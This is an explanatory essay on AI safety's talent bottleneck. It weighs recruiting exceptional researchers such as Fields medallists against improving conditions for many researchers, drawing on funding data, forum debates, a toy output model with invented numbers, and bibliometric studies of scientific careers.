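# AI safety's talent bottleneck: better research conditions or exceptional recruits?

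## The claim and the field it is about

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. It includes experiments on language models, mathematical theory, and studies of how governments and companies should oversee AI. Organisations in the field regularly report that they cannot find the people they need. Some people would address the shortage by finding and recruiting exceptional researchers, while others would improve working conditions for researchers of every ability.

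A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, argued that circumstances matter more than talent. The comment responds to *What can people not smart/technical/"competent" enough for AI research/AI risk work do*, a post about how the vast majority of people, who will never do technical research, might still help. "Geniuses or talented researchers are not that impactful as much as the right policy," the commenter wrote, then listed conditions that help good research flourish, including work environment, education, funding and contact between disciplines. The commenter also included basic needs, because people without healthcare or housing have little attention left for anything beyond survival. The only evidence given is that poor countries have plenty of clever people who never get to use their ability.

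"Policy" here means policy towards research and researchers. It covers how funders pay for projects, how universities train people, and whether a scientist can get equipment, colleagues, a secure job and the right to live where the work is. Elsewhere in AI safety the word usually means AI regulation, but someone could accept the whole comment without having a view on whether governments should restrict AI models.

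The post itself is about geniuses. It suggests providing leading AI researchers with personal chefs, health monitoring and sympathetic company in difficult periods, and gifted children with mentors who would free them from the burden of school. It also raises the question of what ten more productive years would be worth for a researcher such as Chris Olah, known for his work on the inner workings of neural networks. Most of these proposals would also improve conditions, though only for a few people, so the two sides are closer than the comment's wording implies. Both accept that surroundings matter, but they disagree about whose surroundings deserve the money and whether the shortage is of exceptional people or of support.

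### Who does the research and who pays for it

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* defines AI safety narrowly as research focused on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). Wider definitions also include the reliability of AI products that people already use.

Four kinds of institution do AI safety research. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy systems under control. Universities including Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge have research groups, and governments have set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

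In September 2025, about 1,100 people, in full-time equivalents, worked on AI safety at organisations with a recognisable commitment to it, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. These estimates rest on staff pages, public profiles and a good deal of guesswork about how many people at broad institutes spend their time on advanced AI. They miss many Chinese groups and many academics who do relevant work under another label. Some entries are too high. For example, a staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the total. Revisions have mostly raised the estimates for past years, so an undercount is more likely than an overcount. Nobody seems to have a dependable number for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026),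 a review of the published material on hiring and training, lists such an estimate as missing.

Company teams are especially hard to count. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column that appears in Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, even though it included temporary fellows and bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic alone, about three times the 40 included for that company in the 2025 total of 1,100, which suggests how uncertain the overall total is.

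Companies pay their own teams. Much of the remaining money comes from philanthropists, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grants platform Manifund, as updated on 1 November 2026, covers thirteen funders. Their expected giving for the year adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate because the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI resilience grants.

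Governments also contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. In the US, DARPA and the National Science Foundation finance university research through AI Forge. A single nonprofit can draw on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources of FAR.AI's commitments for 2025.

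Staff numbers at safety organisations grew by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year up to 2025. If that pace has held, money is now growing several times faster than the workforce. Some of the extra money will go to computing power and higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for, but the gap still helps explain why funders talk more about people than about money. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

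### What a talent bottleneck can mean

A talent bottleneck is a state in which more or better people would add more to a field's output than more money or ideas would. The image comes from production lines, where the slowest machine limits the output of the whole line. Research has no such strict limit, because adding either money or people produces some extra work even when the other is scarce. The claim that talent is the bottleneck is therefore one of degree, that more or better people would currently add more than the alternatives. It also leaves open which people are missing, and there are at least four possibilities.

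The easiest version of the claim to test is that **too few people apply**, and for technical research the evidence is mostly against it. Many newcomers enter through fellowships, temporary research programmes with a mentor. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many of these accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should complete one in 2026. That is about twice the estimated size of the field a year earlier, though the programmes differ a lot in length and intensity. Yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for.

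Programmes receive thousands of applications and still have empty places, which could mean that selectors want something most applicants lack. In the strong form of this view, which underlies proposals by John Wentworth and Greg Colbourn, the field needs exceptional researchers, whose expected output is many times that of the typical researcher. But the places may also be empty because programmes turned away some exceptional applicants. Reviewers with thousands of forms to read can spend very little time on each, and even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance.

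Junior researchers need guidance, and senior people can guide only so many of them well. MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, identified this shortage of supervisors as the main constraint after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. If that is right, a brilliant recruit who still needs a mentor adds little until a mentor is available. A competent research manager might add more, and the best managers need not be great researchers.

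One version of the claim is that talented people exist but **the field has too few posts for them**. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people, with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy, operations and similar work, described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Their accounts cannot establish how common the problem is, or whether they would have done valuable work in the field. A shortage of grantmakers is a plausible cause, because a nonprofit can create a post only after a funder has examined the project and agreed to pay. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the philanthropic capital now available is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to examine projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. This is itself a shortage of people,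 but it affects researchers by leaving them without an institution to work in.

These shortages can occur together, and relieving one may worsen another. For example, a recruitment campaign that doubles the number of applicants puts more strain on supervision.

### The question and the two answers

The dispute is about how a little more money or effort, added to present spending, would most increase the value of the field's research. It could go toward recruiting exceptional people or toward improving research conditions for people who already do the work or could do it.

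Even if one researcher in a hundred does half of a field's valuable work, recruitment may not be the best use of the next dollar, because recruiters may be unable to recognise such people in advance or may pay for someone who would have come anyway. Evidence that better laboratories raise output does not settle the matter in favour of conditions either, since the improvement might cost more than it returns. Spending on recruitment and spending on conditions can also raise each other's value. An exceptional theorist without a salary produces little theory, and a well-equipped institute may produce a lot of work that leads nowhere if nobody there can choose a good problem.

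People who favour exceptional recruits expect output to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of researchers produces a large share of the results. They expect the tail to matter even more in a pre-paradigmatic field, one without agreed problems, methods or standards of success, because the hard part is finding the right question and most people need to be told what to work on. The LessWrong post similarly claims that "taste/context" for the most important things is extremely rare, and that in the right community it more than makes up for being 1.5 standard deviations lower in intelligence. That figure is the poster's impression and isn't based on data, but the view that research taste is scarce and valuable is common in the field.

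Those who favour better conditions doubt that there is a fixed supply of exceptional people to recruit. They think a researcher's output depends heavily on supervision, colleagues, equipment and time, so a field that provides these will get more from the people it has and discover able people nobody had thought to look for. Spending on conditions also doesn't require betting on particular individuals. The drawback is that institutions are slow to change. Someone replying to the original comment said that working from the top down means meeting bureaucratic requirements. They praised Foresight, which funds work on AI safety and science, because its people care less about such requirements and welcome those with unusual backgrounds.

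In practice, funders both recruit exceptional people and improve research conditions. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. It also pays for its grantees' computing power and salaries. A high salary is hard to classify because it improves a researcher's conditions and is also the most obvious tool for recruiting one.

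### Why papers and citations are poor measures of value

Comparing the two kinds of spending requires a measure of *V*. The usual measures are publications and citations, and both are weak in AI safety.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight. They compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing before release. Counting publications is a good way to examine what institutions choose to study, but it doesn't show whether a given paper made AI safer. The comparison also leaves out nonprofits and government institutes, and paper counts miss the safety work that companies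 don't publish and the hours that senior researchers spend rescuing junior colleagues' projects.

Citations reflect some judgement of the work, since other researchers found it worth mentioning. But they come mostly from people working on similar problems, so popular topics get more of them. This bias would be tolerable if researchers agreed on which problems matter. In AI safety, one researcher may see a heavily cited line of work as the best hope of controlling advanced systems while another considers it irrelevant to the systems that will be dangerous, and the citation count gives neither a reason to change their mind. Experiments do not settle the disagreement quickly either, because much of the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

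The same difficulty is worse in policy work. A grantmaker whose views appear in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* described the feedback loops in policy work as weak and long, and noted that advocates often disagree strongly about which of their actions helped. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for counting because the experts belong to the rival schools. Funding is no better as a measure, since Coefficient Giving treats its funding totals as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it has found.

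Most of the causal evidence on people and conditions comes from older sciences, where papers and citations are the standard measures and specialists agree more closely on what counts as a result. Applying these measures to AI safety would bias the comparison towards better conditions, because counting papers favours anything that helps many competent people finish well-defined projects, such as more supervisors or more computing power. A researcher who spends five years on a question that nobody else thinks worth asking will score badly on every annual count, whether or not the question turns out to be important.

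## The arguments for exceptional recruits and for better conditions

AI safety may need one person with the right idea more than it needs a larger workforce. Colbourn (2023) started from that possibility in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He proposed paying people such as Fields medallists about $5 million each to spend a year on the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

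The fellowship would be by invitation only. He gave the mathematician Terence Tao and the competitive programmer Gennady Korotkevich as examples, but would have accepted anyone whom leading alignment researchers wanted on their "dream team" and who was unlikely to work on the problem otherwise. A contract could last as little as three months or pay as much as $1 billion, and the pay wouldn't depend on results. Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, with one week of reading and one with alignment researchers, and those who took to the subject would get a longer sabbatical. The fellowship could also pay their employers, for example $5 million to Tao's university, UCLA, alongside $10 million to Tao.

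Other programmes were already looking for promising students, and Colbourn saw the biggest gap in recruiting the most exceptional people. He thought outsiders could catch up quickly because the field was so young. A week with the core readings of an introductory course might be enough, and people who had absorbed less of the existing work might see the problem afresh. He contrasted alignment with climate change, where many people would have to build and install a breakthrough energy source even if one person invented it. An alignment proof might only have to convince a small group, who would apply it to a single system, the first AGI.

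Much of the case for a lone genius depends on that comparison. It assumes that alignment has a solution that one person could find and write down, and that whoever builds the first AGI would use it. If safety instead comes from years of testing and correcting successive models, alignment is more like the new energy source, where most of the work comes after the initial idea.

Colbourn wrote the proposal between November 2021 and November 2022. He was about to publish it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable fund had been offering large sums for AI safety, and he felt it was the wrong moment to talk about spending so much. By the time he published, in March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option. A global moratorium on AGI development had become his priority, though he still hoped somebody would try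 the idea.

Nobody he approached had been willing to run the fellowship, and it remains untested. In a later comment he said that people at the main funders knew about the proposal but weren't keen enough to fund even the retreat, probably because they worried about what could go wrong. He had also become much more sceptical that such a gamble would succeed, since time was shorter and it might be impossible to make superhuman AI safe at all.

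Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had talked about a similar plan that would begin later. In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. drafted an email to Tao that cited a podcast interview with Hassabis. In it, Hassabis said he would want Tao on a team of top scientists as AGI drew near, but hadn't quite told him the full plan. P. also drafted an email asking Hassabis why he was waiting, arguing that competitors would carry on if DeepMind paused to work on safety, and that alignment researchers didn't yet have even a basic theory to build on. Colbourn similarly feared that nobody would recognise the right moment, and wanted to bring the scientists together immediately.

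### Objections to buying talent

People disagree about whether money can attract scientists of this rank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had written that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he wanted to work on the problem. But in the comment P. quotes, Yudkowsky said his advisers always told him that you can't pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that this approach hadn't worked particularly well with university professors either.

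A commenter replying to P. offered counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and the Chinese company Huawei recruited four Fields medallists. The commenter couldn't say whether money was the reason in any one case. Colbourn pointed out that the medallists at Huawei still work on subjects close to their earlier research, so Huawei's success shows that a company can hire such people, which is easier than getting them to change subject. Grant data from other sciences (covered in a later section) also suggest that scientists want a lot of extra money before they will switch topics.

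He answered that few of these people have seriously considered what they could do with a very large sum. A mathematician with no interest in luxury might still want to fund scholarships or start an institute. He also cited Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who agreed to work on alignment at OpenAI after receiving a serious offer.

Asking can also do harm. Several people told P. that the draft email to Tao was pushy, since Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement about what was important and urgent. One warned that every clumsy approach makes Tao and others like him less patient with AI safety. This is a reason to let people they already know do the asking, and P. gave up on emailing Tao after hearing that somebody better placed would soon contact him.

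Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that the fellowship would select the wrong people even if everyone invited accepted. Colbourn quotes him as doubting that "legible geniuses from other fields" would produce great alignment work for $5 million each. By "legible" he meant that outsiders can easily see their achievements. He argued that they made their names in fields where it soon becomes clear which results are good, and that they may do much worse in a field where it doesn't. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie. The funders couldn't tell good work from bad either unless Yudkowsky closely supervised them, and he said he didn't have the stamina for that.

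The reply was that this may be true, but somebody should test it. Colbourn offered to contribute a significant fraction of his own wealth. An experiment would answer Yudkowsky's doubts about the recruits but not about the judges, because ten fellows could each produce a paper and the field's experts could still disagree about whether any of the papers mattered.

The same difficulty arises when choosing whom to invite, since it is hard to buy expertise without having some. Colbourn hoped a panel of alignment researchers would solve this, but the researchers belong to rival schools, so a different panel would name a different dream team. He accepted that great achievements owe something to luck and that the best person in one field is rarely the best in another. Michael Jordan, for example, never became a top baseball player. He still thought it safest to choose whoever had achieved most, because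 nobody knows which of the less celebrated candidates would do better. That is a good reason to approach a Fields medallist before an unknown mathematician, but it doesn't show that the medallist is worth $5 million.

Colbourn considered speeding up AI capabilities the most serious risk and said it could defeat the whole plan. A recruit might come to want money and prestige and conclude that building AGI was the way to get more of both. Others might study the arguments, decide the danger was small, and go to work on AGI in good faith. He suggested asking candidates to write a rough research plan before the fellowship began, and continuing only with those who aimed at a central safety problem and understood the stakes. This would screen out people who never cared about safety, but it wouldn't identify those who would later change their minds.

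He also expected some fellows to produce clever work that missed the point but that everyone else would feel obliged to read. He thought a better chance of a real advance justified this.

### Mathematicians who are already leaving

By 2026, AI companies were recruiting leading mathematicians without help from a safety fellowship. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a September 2026 post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues in despair as amateurs use AI to prove theorems that could once have made a career. Senior researchers are joining AI companies, and some very good ones have gone to OpenAI without spending five minutes thinking about whether AI might threaten humanity's survival.

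This weakens Colbourn's worry that recruiting could backfire by drawing brilliant people towards AI who would otherwise have stayed away. Many of them are now coming anyway, so an offer from a safety organisation is less likely to be what draws them in. The mathematician who wrote the post thought it would be much easier to persuade colleagues not to join the companies than to turn them into alignment researchers, which was only a "stretch goal". Private conversations had persuaded about 20 colleagues to put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent, though nobody has checked what they did afterwards. The mathematician doubted that this would work with strangers, because the conversations relied on trust.

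Others in the discussion disagreed about whether mathematicians would have anything useful to do. Between about 2012 and 2014, MIRI had presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. One commenter with past experience of the field now thinks it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. Another said that many of the available questions are too vague or too hard. Some concern what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, for example, and it takes philosophy to work out what an answer would even look like. A working mathematician in the thread agreed. Others named organisations that could use mathematicians straight away, and one had just opened a public collection of more than 100 pages of problems, which AI models had generated while he was writing a survey. It is now easy to produce a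 long list of problems, but someone still has to judge which are worth a year of a very good mathematician's time.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, has already turned his research towards AI safety, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He thinks mathematicians can help prove that systems of many AI agents won't act in unintended ways. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for his institute. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he is joining OpenAI, and the podcast TOE describes this as a temporary departure from academia to work on the company's safety team.

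Tsimerman is about as close to Colbourn's ideal recruit as anyone could be, and his move shows that such people sometimes change fields. But he was already worried about AI, so his move is weak evidence that $5 million would persuade someone who wasn't. He also told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. If he is right, AI will soon make skill at proving theorems easy to obtain, and a recruit like him would be valuable mainly for choosing what to prove.

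### Wentworth's explanation of the shortage

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, also wants stronger recruits, but he begins with what happens to people after they join the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He means that researchers choose easy problems over the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He tries to explain why this happens rather than prove that it does, and refers doubters to earlier posts.

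He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. She learns why it is hard, sees correctly that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. He gets small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest, because funders can see results much more easily than effects on humanity's survival.

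Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies, where a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with that goal.

Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, using a third researcher, Carol, who realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For a few seconds she wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that a simpler version of the problem is a useful first step or that future AI systems will deal with the hard part. He doesn't expect arguing with her to help, because she will find another reason.

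So he looks for people who wouldn't flinch from the hard problems. In his experience, physicists often see a way into these problems as soon as they understand them. He thinks recruits need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't insist on a doctorate and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people who lack this background and found no substitute for years of technical study. He blames the shortage of suitable recruits on student clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says these clubs supply the field with fairly typical science students from fairly typical universities. He would also like new recruits to have a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the people around them reward progress on hard problems.

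In a reply correcting *The Field of AI Alignment*, a representative of the MATS fellowship programme said that only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepts are working professionals. In the latest round, student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures seriously weaken the post's account of where people come from. They don't show whether the recruits have the skills the post calls for, since a professional software engineer may know no more physics than a student does.

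A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems on which extra work is likely to bring progress. A researcher who chooses debate may have compared it with the alternatives and found it more promising, rather than avoided a harder problem out of fear. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The two disagree about whether solving today's easier problems will help with the harder ones later, and researchers' courage has no bearing on that question. Another commenter reversed Wentworth's history of the field, arguing that alignment research was ungrounded speculation until people began to experiment on real models, and that they should have started sooner.

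Persistence can also keep researchers on an irrelevant problem for years. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* points out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once listed 27 disagreements with a similar list by Yudkowsky. Most people must therefore be wrong about something important. The commenter guesses that persisting with the wrong problem has done as much damage as the attraction of easy work. This is a problem for the plan to recruit physicists, because a physicist who immediately sees how to approach a question may only be noticing that it resembles physics.

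Wentworth's diagnosis is largely about incentives, but his main remedy is recruitment. Suppose a physicist takes Alice's place, sees how to approach her problem and needs four years to pursue it. With a six-month grant, the physicist has to show results as soon as Bob does. Greater ability may remove the flinch, but it doesn't help funders judge slow work better. Wentworth's separate community would help with that, and it is an improvement in conditions. If funders became more patient, some people already in the field might also return to problems they had abandoned.

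A physics PhD student who replied to the post gives some idea of what is missing. The student was worried about AI, used to picking up unfamiliar subjects, and willing to work for little money under someone with a grand theory. But their only lead was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to land them on easy problems. One commenter agreed and would have preferred to give such a person $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch. The commenter from MATS defended its mentoring but said that newcomers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so soon, and wanted some of them to have one or two years free of six-month deadlines. The student was roughly the recruit Wentworth had asked for and needed a salary and somebody to work with, though one case doesn't show how many others there are.

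### The case for better conditions

Those who favour better conditions argue that a great deal of ability is wasted. The LessWrong commenter who started this dispute had people in poor countries in mind, but ability can be wasted in richer countries too. Someone who commented on Colbourn's proposal thought AI safety was more of a social scene centred on the San Francisco Bay Area than a research community, and that many people who could do good technical work wouldn't fit in. This commenter suggested that researchers write up their ideas to academic standards, so that a wider variety of people would feel able to take part.

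Another commenter, with a master's degree in computer science from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, a twentieth of what one of Colbourn's fellows would cost. The commenter thought that hiring people who would actually do the work was more realistic than hoping for Terence Tao, and that somebody has to run the tedious experiments. Colbourn asked for evidence of ability and said there was no longer time to start a career in alignment without genius or a new insight.

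Better conditions also help because research builds on other people's work, including work that turns out to be wrong. Before Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, John Nicholson had used a related idea in a theory of atoms that nobody now accepts. Counting only the famous result undervalues the people who made it easier to reach. However, the fact that many people contributed doesn't show that Bohr was replaceable.

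Tsimerman's career, as Quanta Magazine tells it, fits both arguments. He arrived at Princeton with a perfect score from the International Mathematical Olympiad and was soon overwhelmed by how much there was to learn. His adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a problem he could solve and then a series of problems he mostly couldn't, so that he would learn what made them hard. In 2010 Sarnak introduced him to Jonathan Pila, whose method for attacking the André–Oort conjecture, a major problem in number theory and geometry, needed the kind of result Tsimerman was working on. They and Ananth Shankar completed a proof in 2021. A less gifted student might have got nowhere with Sarnak, and Tsimerman might have taken much longer or chosen something else without Sarnak's help.

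Rewards influence even people at this level. In his last two years of eligibility for the Fields Medal, Tsimerman gave up the small projects he enjoyed and worked on the ones he thought the judges would value most. If a prize can change what one of the best mathematicians in the world works on, the terms on which AI safety researchers are paid probably affect their choices too.

Wentworth's argument is also a problem for advocates of better conditions. If most of the field is working on the wrong problems, more computing power and better management will produce more of the wrong research. Advocates need to say which conditions they mean, because funders willing to wait for results might bring Alice back to her problem, while faster computers would mostly help Bob.

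### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to believe. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *a* stand for a researcher's ability and *c* for the conditions that person works in. The output of the field, *Y*, is the sum of ability times conditions over all *n* researchers:

*Y* = *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*c*ₙ

Suppose 1,000 researchers each produce an average of 1 unit of output a year. If better conditions raise everyone's output by 5 percent, the field gains 50 units a year. Now suppose an exceptional recruit has a 30 percent chance of producing 20 units a year and otherwise produces nothing. The expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, so the field would need nine such recruits to match the gain from better conditions.

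At Colbourn's price of $5 million, 6 expected units cost about $833,000 each. Improving conditions is then the better buy if it costs less than about $42,000 per researcher per year. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Gain from better conditions | Expected gain per recruit | Recruits needed to match | Conditions are the better buy below (per researcher per year) |
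|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 6 | 9 | $42,000 |
| Recruit would produce 100 units | 50 | 30 | 2 | $8,000 |
| Chance of success is 10 percent | 50 | 2 | 25 | $125,000 |
| Half the recruits would have come anyway | 50 | 3 | 17 | $83,000 |
| Conditions improve by only 1 percent | 10 | 6 | 2 | $8,000 |
| Field has 200 researchers | 10 | 6 | 2 | $42,000 |

The size of the field affects how many recruits it takes to match the improvement, but not the price per researcher at which better conditions become the better buy. Small changes in beliefs about recruits change that price a lot. Someone who expects 100 units from a successful recruit should spend at most about $8,000 per researcher on a 5 percent improvement, while someone who doubts that funders can tell which recruits will succeed should be willing to spend ten times as much.

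The table assumes that a failed recruit does no harm. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the recruit goes to work on AI capabilities and sets safety back by 40 units, the expected gain falls from 6 to 2, the same as if the chance of success were 10 percent. Improving conditions can also do harm, for example by training people whom AI companies then hire for other work.

Very unequal output can even favour better conditions. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 researchers produce 500 units between them, half of the total. If better conditions raise those ten researchers' output by 10 percent, the gain is 50 units, as much as from raising everybody's output by 5 percent. Helping only those ten may be very cheap if a funder can identify them, which is the reasoning behind the personal chefs in the original LessWrong post.

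Adding up everyone's output also assumes that small results accumulate, which Colbourn would reject. If alignment needs a single solution, a thousand small results may not amount to one large one, and only the best result counts. Suppose the best result so far is worth 50 units and better conditions would raise it by 5 percent, or 2.5 units. A recruit with a 5 percent chance of a result worth 100, which is 50 more than the current best, also adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units in expectation, as much as better conditions for the whole field. A recruit whose best work would be worth 20 adds nothing. People who expect a decisive breakthrough and people who expect steady progress can therefore agree about how able someone is and still disagree about whether to hire them.

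### When supervision limits output

So far, every new researcher can start work at once. The model can also include the shortage of supervisors that MATS reported. Suppose that the field has *J* juniors and *S* seniors, and each senior can guide *k* juniors well. If juniors without guidance produce nothing, then the output of all the juniors is

*a* × *c* × (the smaller of *J* and *kS*)

Suppose a field has 900 juniors and 100 seniors, each senior can guide six juniors, and each guided junior produces 1 unit of output. The seniors can guide 600 juniors, who produce 600 units, and the other 300 produce nothing. Hiring another 100 juniors would leave output at 600. Ten more seniors would add 60 units, and helping each existing senior guide seven juniors would add 100. If the field had only 500 juniors, each new junior would add 1 unit until there were 600, and new seniors would add nothing.

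Unsupervised juniors still produce something. If they manage a fifth of a unit each, 100 more of them add 20 units. The calculation also leaves out the seniors' own research, which supervision takes time away from.

This limit affects whether $5 million is better spent on one exceptional fellow or 20 average juniors. If there are enough supervisors, the juniors add 20 units, far more than the 6 expected from the fellow. Once the supervised places are full, the juniors add only 4 units, and the fellow is the better choice if he or she can work alone. Colbourn assumed that fellows would work alone. He thought it would be silly to supervise people cleverer than their supervisors, and expected established researchers to serve only as a sounding board. But if a fellow took up as much of the seniors' time as three guided juniors, those three would produce 0.6 units instead of 3. The expected gain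 from the fellow would then fall to 3.6 units, slightly less than the 4 from the 20 hires.

Ability and conditions also raise each other's value, because the model multiplies them. Ten researchers with an ability of 2 and conditions of 0.5 produce 10 units. Raising their ability to 3 adds 5 units, and raising their conditions to 1 adds 10. Doing both adds 20, which is 5 more than the separate gains combined.

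Multiplication is the wrong choice if exceptional people hardly depend on their surroundings. Colbourn came close to saying that his fellows hardly do, but Tsimerman, despite his extraordinary talent, relied heavily on Sarnak in his first years at Princeton. Sarnak could also give him problems that other mathematicians agreed were worth solving. AI safety has few advisers who can do that, and it may have none if the pessimists in the September 2026 discussion are right. A brilliant newcomer would then have to find the right problem alone, and Yudkowsky thought success in other fields couldn't predict who would manage that.

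## What career statistics say about person and place

The model in the previous section uses invented values for ability and conditions. Career records from older sciences are the obvious source of real ones, because they show what scientists published, where they worked and how often others cited them. These records confirm that a small share of scientists produces a large share of the work, but the reason is much harder to determine from them.

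In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka noticed a regularity in how many papers scientists publish. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors with *n* papers falls with the square of *n*:

authors with *n* papers = authors with one paper ÷ *n*²

If 100 people in a field publish one paper each, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. The number of people falls roughly with the square of the number of papers. About 155 people publish between one and ten papers, for a total of 294, and the 13 who publish at least five write 30 percent of them. The exponent isn't exactly two in every discipline, but the pattern is similar.

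Citations are very uneven too. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. Only 5 percent had written a paper that got 200 citations within ten years. In the bottom fifth, each physicist's best paper got 20 or fewer.

### How small differences and early luck grow

Figures like these can arise from modest differences in ability as well as from a few people being far more able than everyone else. Top-ranked universities produce up to six times as many future professors as lower-ranked ones. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* explains how this could happen even if their students were only slightly better on average. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve at two universities, that one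 university's students average 0.6 standard deviations higher, and that only people at least three standard deviations above the weaker university's average become professors. The stronger university's students then become professors about six times as often.

Early luck can also compound. A scientist whose first paper happens to do well finds it easier to get grants, students and invitations, which help with the second paper. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and there is good evidence for it. In a European grant competition, applicants who scored just above the funding line won later grant money at about twice the rate of those just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so ability is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

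*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) uses an urn to show how hard it is to tell luck from talent in hindsight. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If drawing black counts as success, everyone starts with a 1/2 chance, but anyone who succeeds the first time has a 2/3 chance the second time. The probability of two successes in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

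In a second process, people differ in talent and their luck never compounds. Each person has a fixed success rate, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that a randomly chosen person succeeds twice in a row is the average of the squared success rate, which is also 1/3. The two processes give the same probability for every longer sequence too, so nobody could tell from records of success alone, however many there were, whether people had differed from the start.

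### The Q model

Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from personal factors. They first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first they wrote, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but the number of papers they wrote each year is enough to explain that timing.

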